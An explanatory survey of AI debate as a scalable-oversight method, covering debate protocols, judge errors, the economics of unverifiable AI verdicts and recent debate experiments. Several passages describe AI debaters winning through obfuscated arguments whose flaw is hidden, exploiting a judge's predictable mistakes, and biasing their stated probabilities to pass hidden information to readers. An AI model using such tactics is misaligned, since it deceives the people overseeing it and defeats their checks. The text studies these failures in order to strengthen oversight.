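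In an online comment, Irving describes amplification and debate as ways to speed up the same large evaluation. In principle, people could work through every branch themselves, and the methods are meant to reach the same answer with much less work. Their safety therefore depends both on whether the full evaluation would give a safe result, even after small disturbances, and on whether training reaches that result. If people are systematically biased, even the full evaluation may fail. Irving thinks some protocols could tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, so the method used to speed up the evaluation might still help a little.

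### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem unrealistically assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, an honest debater might have to do an impossible amount of work to expose a lie that took almost no work to tell. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. "Doubly efficient" means that both the debaters and the judge have a manageable amount of work.

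The protocol needs a procedure that people could follow in principle, which can include steps that require human judgement, such as "Read each of these 10,000 documents and say whether it describes the invention." If each step has a fixed answer, Alice can carry out the procedure and write down every result. Bob repeats the work and points to any result he disputes, and the judge checks only that one. On its own, a report that no earlier document describes an invention gives the examiner nothing to read, but under this protocol Bob has a strong reason to name any document that does.

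Human answers often vary, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also cover procedures whose steps involve chance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes this version. Alice claims that the whole procedure would end in "yes" at least two thirds of the time. At each step, she states the probability of a "yes". The debaters jointly draw a random number that neither controls, and this number and Alice's probability determine the step's result. Bob either accepts the result or stops the debate and says that her probability is wrong. If he stops it, the judge collects fresh human answers to that step and compares their average with Alice's probability. If he never stops it, the last step decides the winner. If Alice is honest and her claim is true, she wins with probability at least two thirds, whatever Bob does.

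The number of answers the judge must collect doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but it does depend on how sensitive the procedure is. If a slight shift in every answer's probability can shift the final result's probability by at most K times as much, the number of answers needed grows with the square of K. Even for K = 1, Holland and colleagues' version requires roughly 29 million answers to the disputed step. Much of that number comes from loose bounds in the proof, but the judge still has to distinguish probabilities that differ by one part in 600, which takes hundreds of thousands of answers under any method. In practice, an AI model would have to predict the human answers, as Irving and colleagues suggested for saving human time, and the model's errors could then also affect the result.

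When no such sampling is needed, the judge may have very little to read. Suppose a computation has a million steps, each of which combines two earlier yes-or-no results into a new one. Alice writes down all the results, and Bob names a step that he says is wrong. Naming one of a million steps takes 20 binary digits, and the judge then looks up the step's two inputs and its result, which makes 23 digits in all. A billion steps would require 33. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much a human judge must read, which they call "debate query complexity". A low count doesn't help if Bob can't tell which step is wrong.

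### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can beat an equally capable honest one. Suppose Alice's valuation is too high because one of the 10,000 claims is wrong, and she built the case so that even she doesn't know which one. Bob may be sure that the valuation is wrong, perhaps because three similar firms have just sold for half as much, but the rules require him to dispute one particular claim at each level. If he guesses, he reaches the error once in 10,000 debates and loses the rest.

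The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he doubts a long argument, because a sound argument of the same length might look the same. The doubly-efficient protocol avoids this problem by requiring a procedure that an honest debater can carry out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reports that natural recursive protocols still have the problem when debaters may instead break a question into parts as they go.

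In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Alice, the prover, states ten sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If Bob thinks that one of the ten is false but can't tell which, he can give each a probability of 90%. Alice gains only if she can show that one of the estimates is wrong, which she can't do if she doesn't know where the flaw is.

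This protocol works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims don't overturn the conclusion. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out two further limits. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it could fail on a particular one. Bob's winning strategy also depends, possibly in a complicated way, on how Alice is cheating, which makes it harder to train debaters to play well.

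Li and colleagues remove both limits with a simpler rule. After Alice breaks up her claim, Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to individual errors, in which case she loses, or chooses a sub-claim to continue with. Their example is a claim about statistics that counts as true if a majority of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice lists two thirds of the papers as meeting both conditions. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those on her list. Each random pick from the list therefore gives Bob at least a one in four chance of finding a misdescribed paper. Eleven picks give him a better than 95% chance of catching her, whether the field has 99 papers or 9,900. If Alice had claimed that only 50 of 99 papers support her, a single misdescribed paper would overturn the conclusion,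 and Bob could object that the argument is too sensitive.

Li and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If a claim is false, picking one of its sub-claims at random, with well-chosen probabilities, gives a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with two thirds of the papers, ρ is 4. Over d levels, the chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1/ρ^d. In the valuation tree, where all ten sub-claims must hold, ρ is 10 and Bob's chance is one in 10,000. He would need about 30,000 debates for a 95% chance of exposing the error.

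Suppose instead that a claim is true whenever at least six of its ten sub-claims are, and Alice says nine are. If the claim is false, at least four of those nine must be false, so ρ is 9/4. Over four levels, Bob's chance is about one in 26, and 76 debates are enough. The tree is no smaller, and Bob knows no more about where the errors are.

Under the new protocol, honest play is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better with fragile arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Better rules alone therefore won't make debate reliable when an argument is fragile and nobody can find its flaw. They consider it natural to leave such arguments out, since people should distrust an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgements and fails if any one of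 them is wrong. This is good advice, but some questions can't avoid the problem, because one wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof and one earlier document can defeat a patent.

### When a debater can predict the judge's mistakes

Theorems about debate generally treat the judge's answer on the final claim as the truth. Zhang and colleagues make this point about both doubly-efficient debate and related single-adviser methods. If the judge is systematically wrong about something, honest play under these theorems means predicting the judge's wrong answer.

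One way to deal with human error is to require arguments that still hold when some of the human answers are wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, points out that a procedure can avoid a systematic mistake only by finding other questions that people answer correctly. The post describes a game in which a player with unlimited computing power can win only if she has an argument that survives errors in a small fraction of the human answers.

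Under the valuation tree's six-of-ten rule, an honest Alice can concede a true claim that she expects the judge to reject and still win with the other nine. If all ten claims had to hold, conceding one would lose her the debate. But someone has to decide how large ε should be. In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asks how an experiment could measure ε when many of the questions have no ground truth to compare with the human answers. Even if the theorem is right, a funder may be unsure whether it applies.

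Another proposal is to use a jury. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce "judge hacking", the exploitation of a judge's errors, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). They also warn that a jury keeps any bias its members share. If three judges each misjudge 0.1% of the bottom claims, and their errors are independent, a majority vote misjudges only about three claims in a million. About 97% of valuation trees then contain no misjudged claim, compared with one in 22,000 with a single judge.

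Shared errors do much more damage here than in ordinary voting, because a debater searches for them. If each of the three judges misjudges ten claims and they have only one of those in common, the jury removes 90% of the errors, but Bob can still win every time by steering the debate towards the shared one. Current AI judges seem to share many mistakes. The best three-judge jury in *SLMJury* (2026) was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicted juries' accuracy well only when it allowed for correlated errors.

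The theory in *RoPoLL* shows that one corrupted judge can shift a simple average of a jury's scores by any amount, and the paper proposes a rule that tolerates corruption in up to half the jury. The rule should work well when a few judges break down or cheat. It is much less promising when most of the jury makes the same honest mistake, because it cannot identify which judges are wrong.

### Slanted transcripts and facts that have to be learned

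A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the people who read it. A debater can usually win with true statements in many ways, and so can choose the facts, framing and order that also serve some other aim. Suppose a fund asks whether a battery company is worth $2 billion, and the correct answer is yes. Alice, arguing yes, could win with accurate evidence about either the company's patents or its rival's factory fires. A partner at the fund who reads about the fires might sell the fund's shares in the rival, although nobody debated that sale.

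Holland and colleagues prove that the doubly-efficient protocol lets Alice convey information about a hidden matter that the judge was never asked to assess. The protocol tolerates small inaccuracies in her probabilities, because people's answers can't be measured perfectly. She can bias her numbers within that tolerance to convey the information, with little effect on her chance of winning. The total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds, which leaves less room for bias but gives the judge more work. Their result concerns how much information the transcript carries, and doesn't show that a reader would notice the information or act on it. A funder who sees only the verdict can't be influenced in this way.

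Debate theory has also concentrated on questions that an AI system could answer by computing for long enough. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that AI systems are more likely to surpass people by learning facts about the world. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. It probably doesn't solve the hardest cases that a mathematician could construct. For questions like this, a winning argument has to exist, and the debaters have to learn from verdicts on earlier debates what the judge will accept.

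Lechner and colleagues prove that, in some cases, debaters who play against each other never learn to give the right answers, although debaters who cooperate learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Competition may prevent learning because a debater trying to win has little reason to make the arguments that would reveal most about the judge.

They also find that a few bad verdicts can do lasting harm. Suppose the best learner makes d mistakes in total when the judge is flawless. In some problems, k misjudged debates force the learner to make mistakes in proportion to d times k. If people instead labelled the answers directly and mislabelled k of them, the learner's mistakes would eventually be close to k. In debate, the learner's error rate might therefore stay well above the judge's. These are constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often this happens in real training. But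 they undermine the assumption that a judge who is nearly always right will produce a system that is too.

### Patents, papers and investments

A patent claim, the sentence that defines what a patent covers, meets more of these conditions than a scientific paper does, and an investment case meets the fewest.

| Condition | Patent claim | Scientific paper | Investment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge can check the bottom claims now | Mostly, for novelty | Data and code, yes; interpretation, less so | Past accounts, yes; forecasts, no |
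| The debaters can show the judge the evidence | Yes, for published documents | Only if the authors share it | Often not, as much of it is confidential |
| One wrong sub-claim leaves the conclusion standing | No, for novelty | No for a proof; sometimes for an experiment | Seldom, for a young firm |
| An honest opponent can find the flaw | Often, by searching | Often, unless the data are fabricated | Often only once results arrive |

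Debate suits questions of novelty because a single earlier document can disprove a claim that an invention is new, and an opponent who finds one can show it to the examiner. The debate can then be very short. Debate gives no protection if the document is in a foreign archive and neither debater can find it. Debate suits questions of obviousness less well, because the answer depends on what a skilled person would have thought of, and a debater can learn which arguments an examiner finds persuasive.

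Formal proofs hardly need debate because a small program can check every step. Debate could help most with experimental papers, since an opponent can reanalyse the data and point to one suspicious choice. Li and colleagues give the example of a researcher who calculates hundreds of statistics for different groups and then reports the most surprising one. The finished paper doesn't show the unreported attempts, so the debaters need the full record of the work, just as they would need to see a coin to settle whether it landed heads. Irving and colleagues set the same condition when they say that evidence shown to the judge must not itself be a lie.

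The value of a young company often depends on several factors multiplied together, such as the size of a market, the company's share of it and its profit margin. If any one of them is half what Alice says, the valuation should be halved too, so her case is fragile in the way that Li and colleagues' protocol forbids. Some of the bottom claims are also about the future. A judge in 2026 can check last year's invoices but can't check that sales will double by 2036, so the judge has to decide that claim by how plausible it seems.

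Overman and Bayati prove a guarantee that doesn't require overseers to understand the work. Their method compares an AI system's proposed actions with a cautious default, becoming stricter after each bad outcome and more lenient after good ones. In the long run, it keeps the rate of bad outcomes at or below a chosen target, even if an adversary changes the circumstances. But the method can adjust only once the outcome of each decision is known. Tests can show the outcome of a software change within minutes, whereas a fund that makes ten-year investments would keep making them for a decade before the first correction.

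## Economic models of markets and funders that rely on AI verdicts

A buyer who can't check an AI judge's verdict still has to decide what an approval is worth. Economists have studied decisions like this for decades in markets for used cars, repairs and shares. Their models help predict when trade will collapse, when buyers will overpay and who has a reason to look more closely.

### Used cars and approved inventions

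*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained how bad goods can drive out good ones. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but buyers don't, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

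In Akerlof's used-car example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers at 1.5 times its quality, so every car should change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so buyers, who can't tell them apart, will pay only 0.75. The same problem arises at every price, and nobody trades.

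A judge can make some trade possible in such a market. If the goods are inventions and an AI judge passes all those with quality above 1, every owner of a passed invention will sell at a price of 2. Buyers will pay up to 2.25, because the average quality is 1.5. If the judge also passes a random share of the worse half, the owners of the best inventions withdraw once that share exceeds 20%, and above 25% nobody trades at any price.

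This collapse occurs only if buyers know how often the judge is wrong. If it passes 30% of the worse half of inventions but buyers think it passes none, they will pay up to 2.25 for inventions that are worth 1.90 to them on average. Trade could therefore be brisk in a market that relies on AI verdicts either because the judge is good or because nobody has noticed that it is bad.

### Verdicts that stay doubtful after purchase

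Someone who buys a defective used car, or "lemon", usually finds out before long. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality buyers can't judge even after paying. For example, a car owner may know that a repaired car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. With other credence goods, such as organic food, buyers may never observe the quality at all.

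An AI verdict on a research proposal is a credence good, meaning that the buyer can't easily judge its quality even after using it. If a funded project fails, the AI judge may have made a mistake, or the project may have been sound but unlucky. If the judge rejects a project, the funder may never learn anything more about it.

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) describe three ways for an expert to exploit a buyer who cannot check the expert's work. A company that sells AI verdicts could likewise sell an expensive evaluation when a quick one would do, give a quick score when the work needed a full reanalysis, or charge for ten runs of the model and do only one. Dulleck et al. cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations, which suggests that experts treat customers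 differently when the customers know less.

### Why someone must be paid to look

Financial markets offer a partial solution, because anyone who discovers that an asset is overpriced can profit by selling it. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed why such trading can't correct prices completely. In their model, traders can pay to learn something about an asset's future return. Their trades move the price, which reveals part of what they know to traders who paid nothing. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay for information, but then the price would contain none and someone could profit by buying some. Prices therefore have to stay inaccurate enough for informed traders to earn back what they paid.

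In the version that they solve fully, the price fails to reflect this share of what traders could learn:

(e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here c is the cost of the information, a is the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the ratio of learnable to unlearnable variation in returns. When the cost is small, halving it roughly halves the amount of information missing from the price.

A cheap AI judge seems to reduce the cost of becoming informed in just this way. But informed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model learn something true. If traders all buy verdicts from the same biased judge, the price will reflect its bias too. Finding that bias would require paying experts for a separate check, which may cost as much as before. Grossman and Stiglitz also expected trade to dwindle when nearly everyone is informed, because traders no longer disagree. Trade could dwindle in the same way when traders share one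 AI judge, even if the judge is wrong.

Grant funders can't count on even this imperfect correction. Nobody can buy or sell shares in a grant, so an outsider who knows a project is worthless can't easily profit from saying so.

### What 140 approvals are worth

The lax judge from the earlier example approves 45 sound projects and 95 unsound ones. Suppose each project costs 1 to carry out and returns 3 if it is sound and nothing if it isn't. An approved project is worth 3 × 45/140, or 0.96, on average, which is slightly less than it costs. Investors who believe the judge approves only 2% of unsound work will pay up to 3 × 45/64, or 2.11.

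At that price, investors pay 295 for 140 projects that will return 135, so they overpay by 160. If they attribute the many approvals to an unusually good pool, they will pay even more, up to 2.63 per project.

The high price also attracts worse proposals. An applicant who wins approval can sell the project's returns for 2.11, spend 1 on the work and keep 1.11. Since an unsound proposal has a 10% chance of approval, submitting one is profitable on average if it costs less than about 0.11 to write. If another 1,000 unsound proposals arrive, the judge will approve 100 of them, and the average approved project will be worth only 0.56. Quality falls as it does in Akerlof's market, but the price stays at 2.11 because investors haven't noticed the decline.

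If experts could assess the projects, an audit of 20 randomly chosen approvals would probably expose the error. Investors would expect 14 of the 20 to be sound, but the chance of more than 10 being sound is only about 2%.

Someone still has to pay for the audit. Suppose checking a project costs as much as carrying it out, so the audit costs 20. An investor who planned to buy all 140 projects would pay this to avoid overpaying by 160. If ten investors each planned to buy 14 projects, each would overpay by only 16, so none would pay for the audit alone. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

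If experts can't assess the projects, investors have to wait for the returns. These will clearly show the error, with 45 successes instead of the expected 98 or so. But if investors buy one batch a year and returns take ten years, they will have bought ten batches by then and overpaid by 1,600. Investors who sell early have little reason to worry, because someone who buys at 2.11 and sells at the same price two years later loses nothing. The loss falls on whoever owns the project when the results arrive.

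### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that unverified work will spread through the whole economy as AI improves. They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate it falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify the result is

w × t/S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. Waiting counts as a cost because whoever vouches for the work remains responsible until any error appears. By this formula, the same expert's verdict on a ten-year investment costs 60 times as much as one on a battery that takes two months to test.

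In Catalini and colleagues' model, firms automate a task when AI does it for less than a person's wage, and people can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a set budget. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in the "Runaway Risk Zone". The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect this gap to widen because growing computing power eventually makes every task cheap to automate, while human experience limits verification.

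A firm may deploy AI in this zone because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose $1 million of checking would prevent $5 million of expected harm. A firm that pays for only 10% of the harm would spend $1 million to save itself $500,000, so it won't check. It would check only if it bore more than 20% of the harm. Each firm's checking also produces tools and knowledge that others can use for free, so every firm has a reason to wait for the others. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, the cheaper unchecked work drives checked work out of the market, as in the market for lemons.

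The supply of competent checkers may shrink too. In the model, people gain experience through routine work or simulated practice, and this experience fades over time. If AI takes over half of the routine work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by half, and verification costs twice as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is evidence of fewer junior jobs, but doesn't yet show that the next generation of experts will be worse at checking. Developers can also use experts' corrections of AI's work to train AI systems to replace those experts.

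The proposed remedies change the terms in the model. Liability rules and compulsory insurance would make firms spend more on verification. Simulated practice would rebuild experience, and better monitoring would reveal errors sooner. Developers could also design AI systems to default to caution when oversight is weak. Catalini and colleagues also recommend cryptographic records of which model, data and people produced a result. (Catalini co-created the digital currency project Libra, according to MIT Sloan.) Such records would help establish who is responsible for a verdict, but they can't show that the verdict is right.

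The main results follow from the equations in a few lines: more computing power expands what AI can do cheaply, lost practice raises the cost of verification, and a larger budget makes more tasks verifiable. Most of the argument therefore depends on the assumptions. Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and assume that automation reduces human practice. They also assume that when AI checks AI, shared blind spots greatly increase the errors, but they neither derive nor estimate the size of this effect. They leave the full formal treatment of verification markets to a later version.

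The measurability gap can be zero even when people verify none of the AI's work. This happens if AI can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can afford to verify only the other half. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from automated work that people can't afford to verify, but they still use the gap to predict how far AI systems will drift from human intentions. The case for giving experts more experience depends on their pay. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, doubling an expert's experience makes verification 41% more expensive. Training many more experts might prevent this by making them less scarce.

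The magazine Farsight praised the paper's clear analysis but complained that it "fails its titular promise of simplicity". Other economists' models, which Catalini and colleagues discuss, challenge the paper more seriously. In Pascual Restrepo's model, once AI can do all essential work, growth follows computing power, and people don't need to verify the work. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 0.53% over ten years, partly because tasks without objective measures of success will be hard to automate. If he is right, firms will leave much of the hard-to-verify work to people. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate it anyway, because AI can produce work that scores well on short-term measures long before anyone sees the real outcome. They and Acemoglu disagree about whether buyers will accept such work, and the paper's model doesn't settle the question.

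### One good judge or two weaker ones

Decisions can get worse when everyone adopts the same AI judge, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved this for two firms that each hire one candidate. Each firm can rank candidates using its own reviewers or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

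In a simple example, two funders can each back one project, and only one project in the pool is a breakthrough. The AI judge ranks it first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. Each funder's own reviewers rank it first 50% of the time and otherwise far down the list. The two groups of reviewers make mistakes independently of each other and of the AI. The table gives a funder's chance of backing the breakthrough.

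| | Rival uses the AI judge | Rival uses its own reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Funder uses the AI judge | 36% | 45% |
| Funder uses its own reviewers | 35% | 37.5% |

Each funder does better with the AI judge whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Together they then back the breakthrough 72% of the time, compared with 75% if both had kept their own reviewers. The AI judge is better at choosing one project, but when its first choice is wrong, its second choice is seldom the breakthrough either. A separate group of reviewers gives another chance to find it. The combined chance is highest, at 80%, when one funder uses the AI judge and the other uses reviewers, but the funder with the reviewers would want to switch.

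Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem applies under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, for any level of reviewer accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would do better in total if both kept their reviewers. A sufficiently accurate algorithm still makes them better off in total. In the two-funder example, sharing the AI judge becomes better than using two groups of reviewers once the judge puts the breakthrough in its top two more than 75% of the time.

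Later papers differ on how much this matters. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same people are rejected everywhere. But they find that several algorithms provide better information than one if each is about as good as the single one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there doesn't seem grave. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

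### Who would correct the price

Dulleck and colleagues tested several possible safeguards in an experiment with 936 people. Sellers knew whether a buyer needed a cheap or an expensive treatment, but buyers didn't. In some versions of the game, liability rules required sellers to provide a treatment that would solve the buyer's problem. In others, sellers could charge only for what they had provided, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, or buyers could choose among competing sellers.

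Liability made the crucial difference. Honest charging had at best a minor effect, although standard theory predicted that it would be enough on its own. Reputation did little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because the quality sellers provided was often too low.

The experiment is good evidence for liability when someone can establish what the buyer needed. Its rules simply prevented sellers from providing too little, whereas a court that had to rule on an AI judge's verdict would need to know the right answer or wait for the outcome.

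A guarantee could hold the judge's vendor responsible without a court assessing the original work. Suppose the vendor promises to pay 1 for each approved project that proves unsound. This would cost the vendor an average of 0.68 per approval with the lax judge and 0.30 with the strict one. A vendor that charged 0.40 for a guaranteed verdict would make money only with the strict judge, so buyers could take the guarantee as a sign of quality. But the vendor may not know its own judge's error rate, and if outcomes take ten years, it may no longer exist when payments are due.

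Insurers would face the same uncertainty on a larger scale. An insurer that trusted the judge's reputation for strictness would expect about 42 failures among the 140 approved projects, but 95 would fail. Selling more policies wouldn't spread this risk, because they would all depend on the same judge. Applicants who knew their projects were weak would also be the most eager to buy insurance, as in Akerlof's account of health insurance. Catalini and colleagues expect a few large underwriters to dominate the market for insuring AI's work. If those firms relied on similar judges, their errors would be correlated too.

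Short sellers, who borrow an asset, sell it and hope to buy it back for less, could gain 1.15 on each overpriced project. Someone who had paid 20 for an audit would recover the cost by selling 18 projects short. But if borrowing costs 6% of the price each year, the fees would exceed the gain after about nine years. A short seller who was right could therefore still lose money if other investors took longer than that to accept the evidence. Publishing the audit would help if those investors could understand it. Short selling is also seldom possible with unlisted companies.

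The value of competing judges depends heavily on whether applicants or investors choose between them. Suppose two lax judges make independent errors. If applicants can try both and need only one approval, 19% of unsound proposals pass, and only 22% of approved projects are sound. If investors require both approvals, only 1% of unsound proposals pass, and 81% of approved projects are sound, compared with 70% for the strict judge alone. However, requiring both approvals also rejects 19% of sound proposals. If the two judges make all the same mistakes, requiring both approvals is no better than requiring one.

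## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a weaker judge

A funder could have an AI opponent challenge every application before the judge decides. The theorems establish when this would work if the debaters played perfectly, but not whether today's AI models argue well enough or judges can follow them. Since 2022, researchers have tested debate on questions with known answers, using people or weaker AI models as judges. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

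### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Many early experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a design in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't. Each debater defends one answer and can show the judge verified quotations. In the consultancy version, a single consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so a judge who guesses scores 50% in both versions.

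Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve people's answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) then showed that stronger AI debaters could help weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more.

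Some of that benefit probably came from the quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and point out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the text too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried maths, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate beat consultancy by a smaller margin on these problems, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

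Both situations occur in practice. An investor who hasn't seen a company's contracts is like the judge who hasn't read the story, so a debater can help by quoting the right clause. A reviewer who has the whole paper but can't follow it is in a harder position.

### Code, logic and maths

Elasky and colleagues studied the harder position in May 2026. In their version of debate, a strong model (the proposer) solves a problem, and a second copy of it (the critic) decides whether to agree. Both make speeches, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In consultancy, only the proposer speaks. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule behind some example grids.

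The judges' scores are macro-F1 scores, which stop a judge from doing well by approving everything. The F1 score for right answers combines the share of the judge's approved answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge approves. A second F1 score does the same for wrong answers and rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60% of answers are right, a judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 37.5 out of 100.

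In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added maths problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The table gives the macro-F1 for all eight combinations of task and models.

| Task | Debater / judge | Judge reads the answer only | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
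| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

On the original code and logic tasks, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the larger Qwen models' gain on code from 14 points to 7. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers, which is the improvement a funder would want most. Their false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before.

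However, consultancy is a weak baseline. On maths, the gpt-oss judge did as well after reading the answer alone as after a debate, and did worse after consultancy, so debate came out ahead of consultancy there only because one-sided advocacy had misled the judge. Compared with reading the answer alone, debate raised the judge's score by 15 to 19 points in three rows of the table and by 5 points in a fourth. It made almost no difference in three other rows, and it lowered the smallest judge's score on maths by 5 points.

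Elasky and colleagues attribute debate's success to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. They reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict. In the three successful pairings, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate, perhaps because it relied on the critic's opinion. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

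Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Harder questions may explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". That is hard to reconcile with the transcripts, unless judges often work through a check and still reach the critic's conclusion.

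Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. The benefit of these debates therefore came from a single independent critique. In the code tests, a second consultant arguing for its own answer didn't provide the same benefit.

A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced, even if they are random. Elasky and colleagues replied that, in the Qwen code test, random judges with the same approval rates would differ by about 1 point, far less than the 14 they observed. In plain accuracy, debate led consultancy by 2.5 to 11 points in the five combinations they count as successes for debate. The reader also objected that a critic who is free to agree is more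 like a second evaluator than an opponent. This difference matters when comparing these results with those from other experiments.

### People and AI models as judges of scientific claims

Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question had one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 were each assigned one to defend, in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited 507 people, split them among five versions of the experiment and had each person judge a single question before and after the exchange. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a wrong one.

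In the version with an ordinary debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it stayed roughly the same, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result is encouraging, but less impressive than a 16-point gain sounds, because judges who started at 41% would also have risen to about 50% by tossing coins. With around 100 people in each version, the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points either way, so the judges may have ended up no better than chance.

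After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people a different question on the same topic, to see whether they had learned something general. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate. The researchers took this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the result wasn't significantly better than chance.

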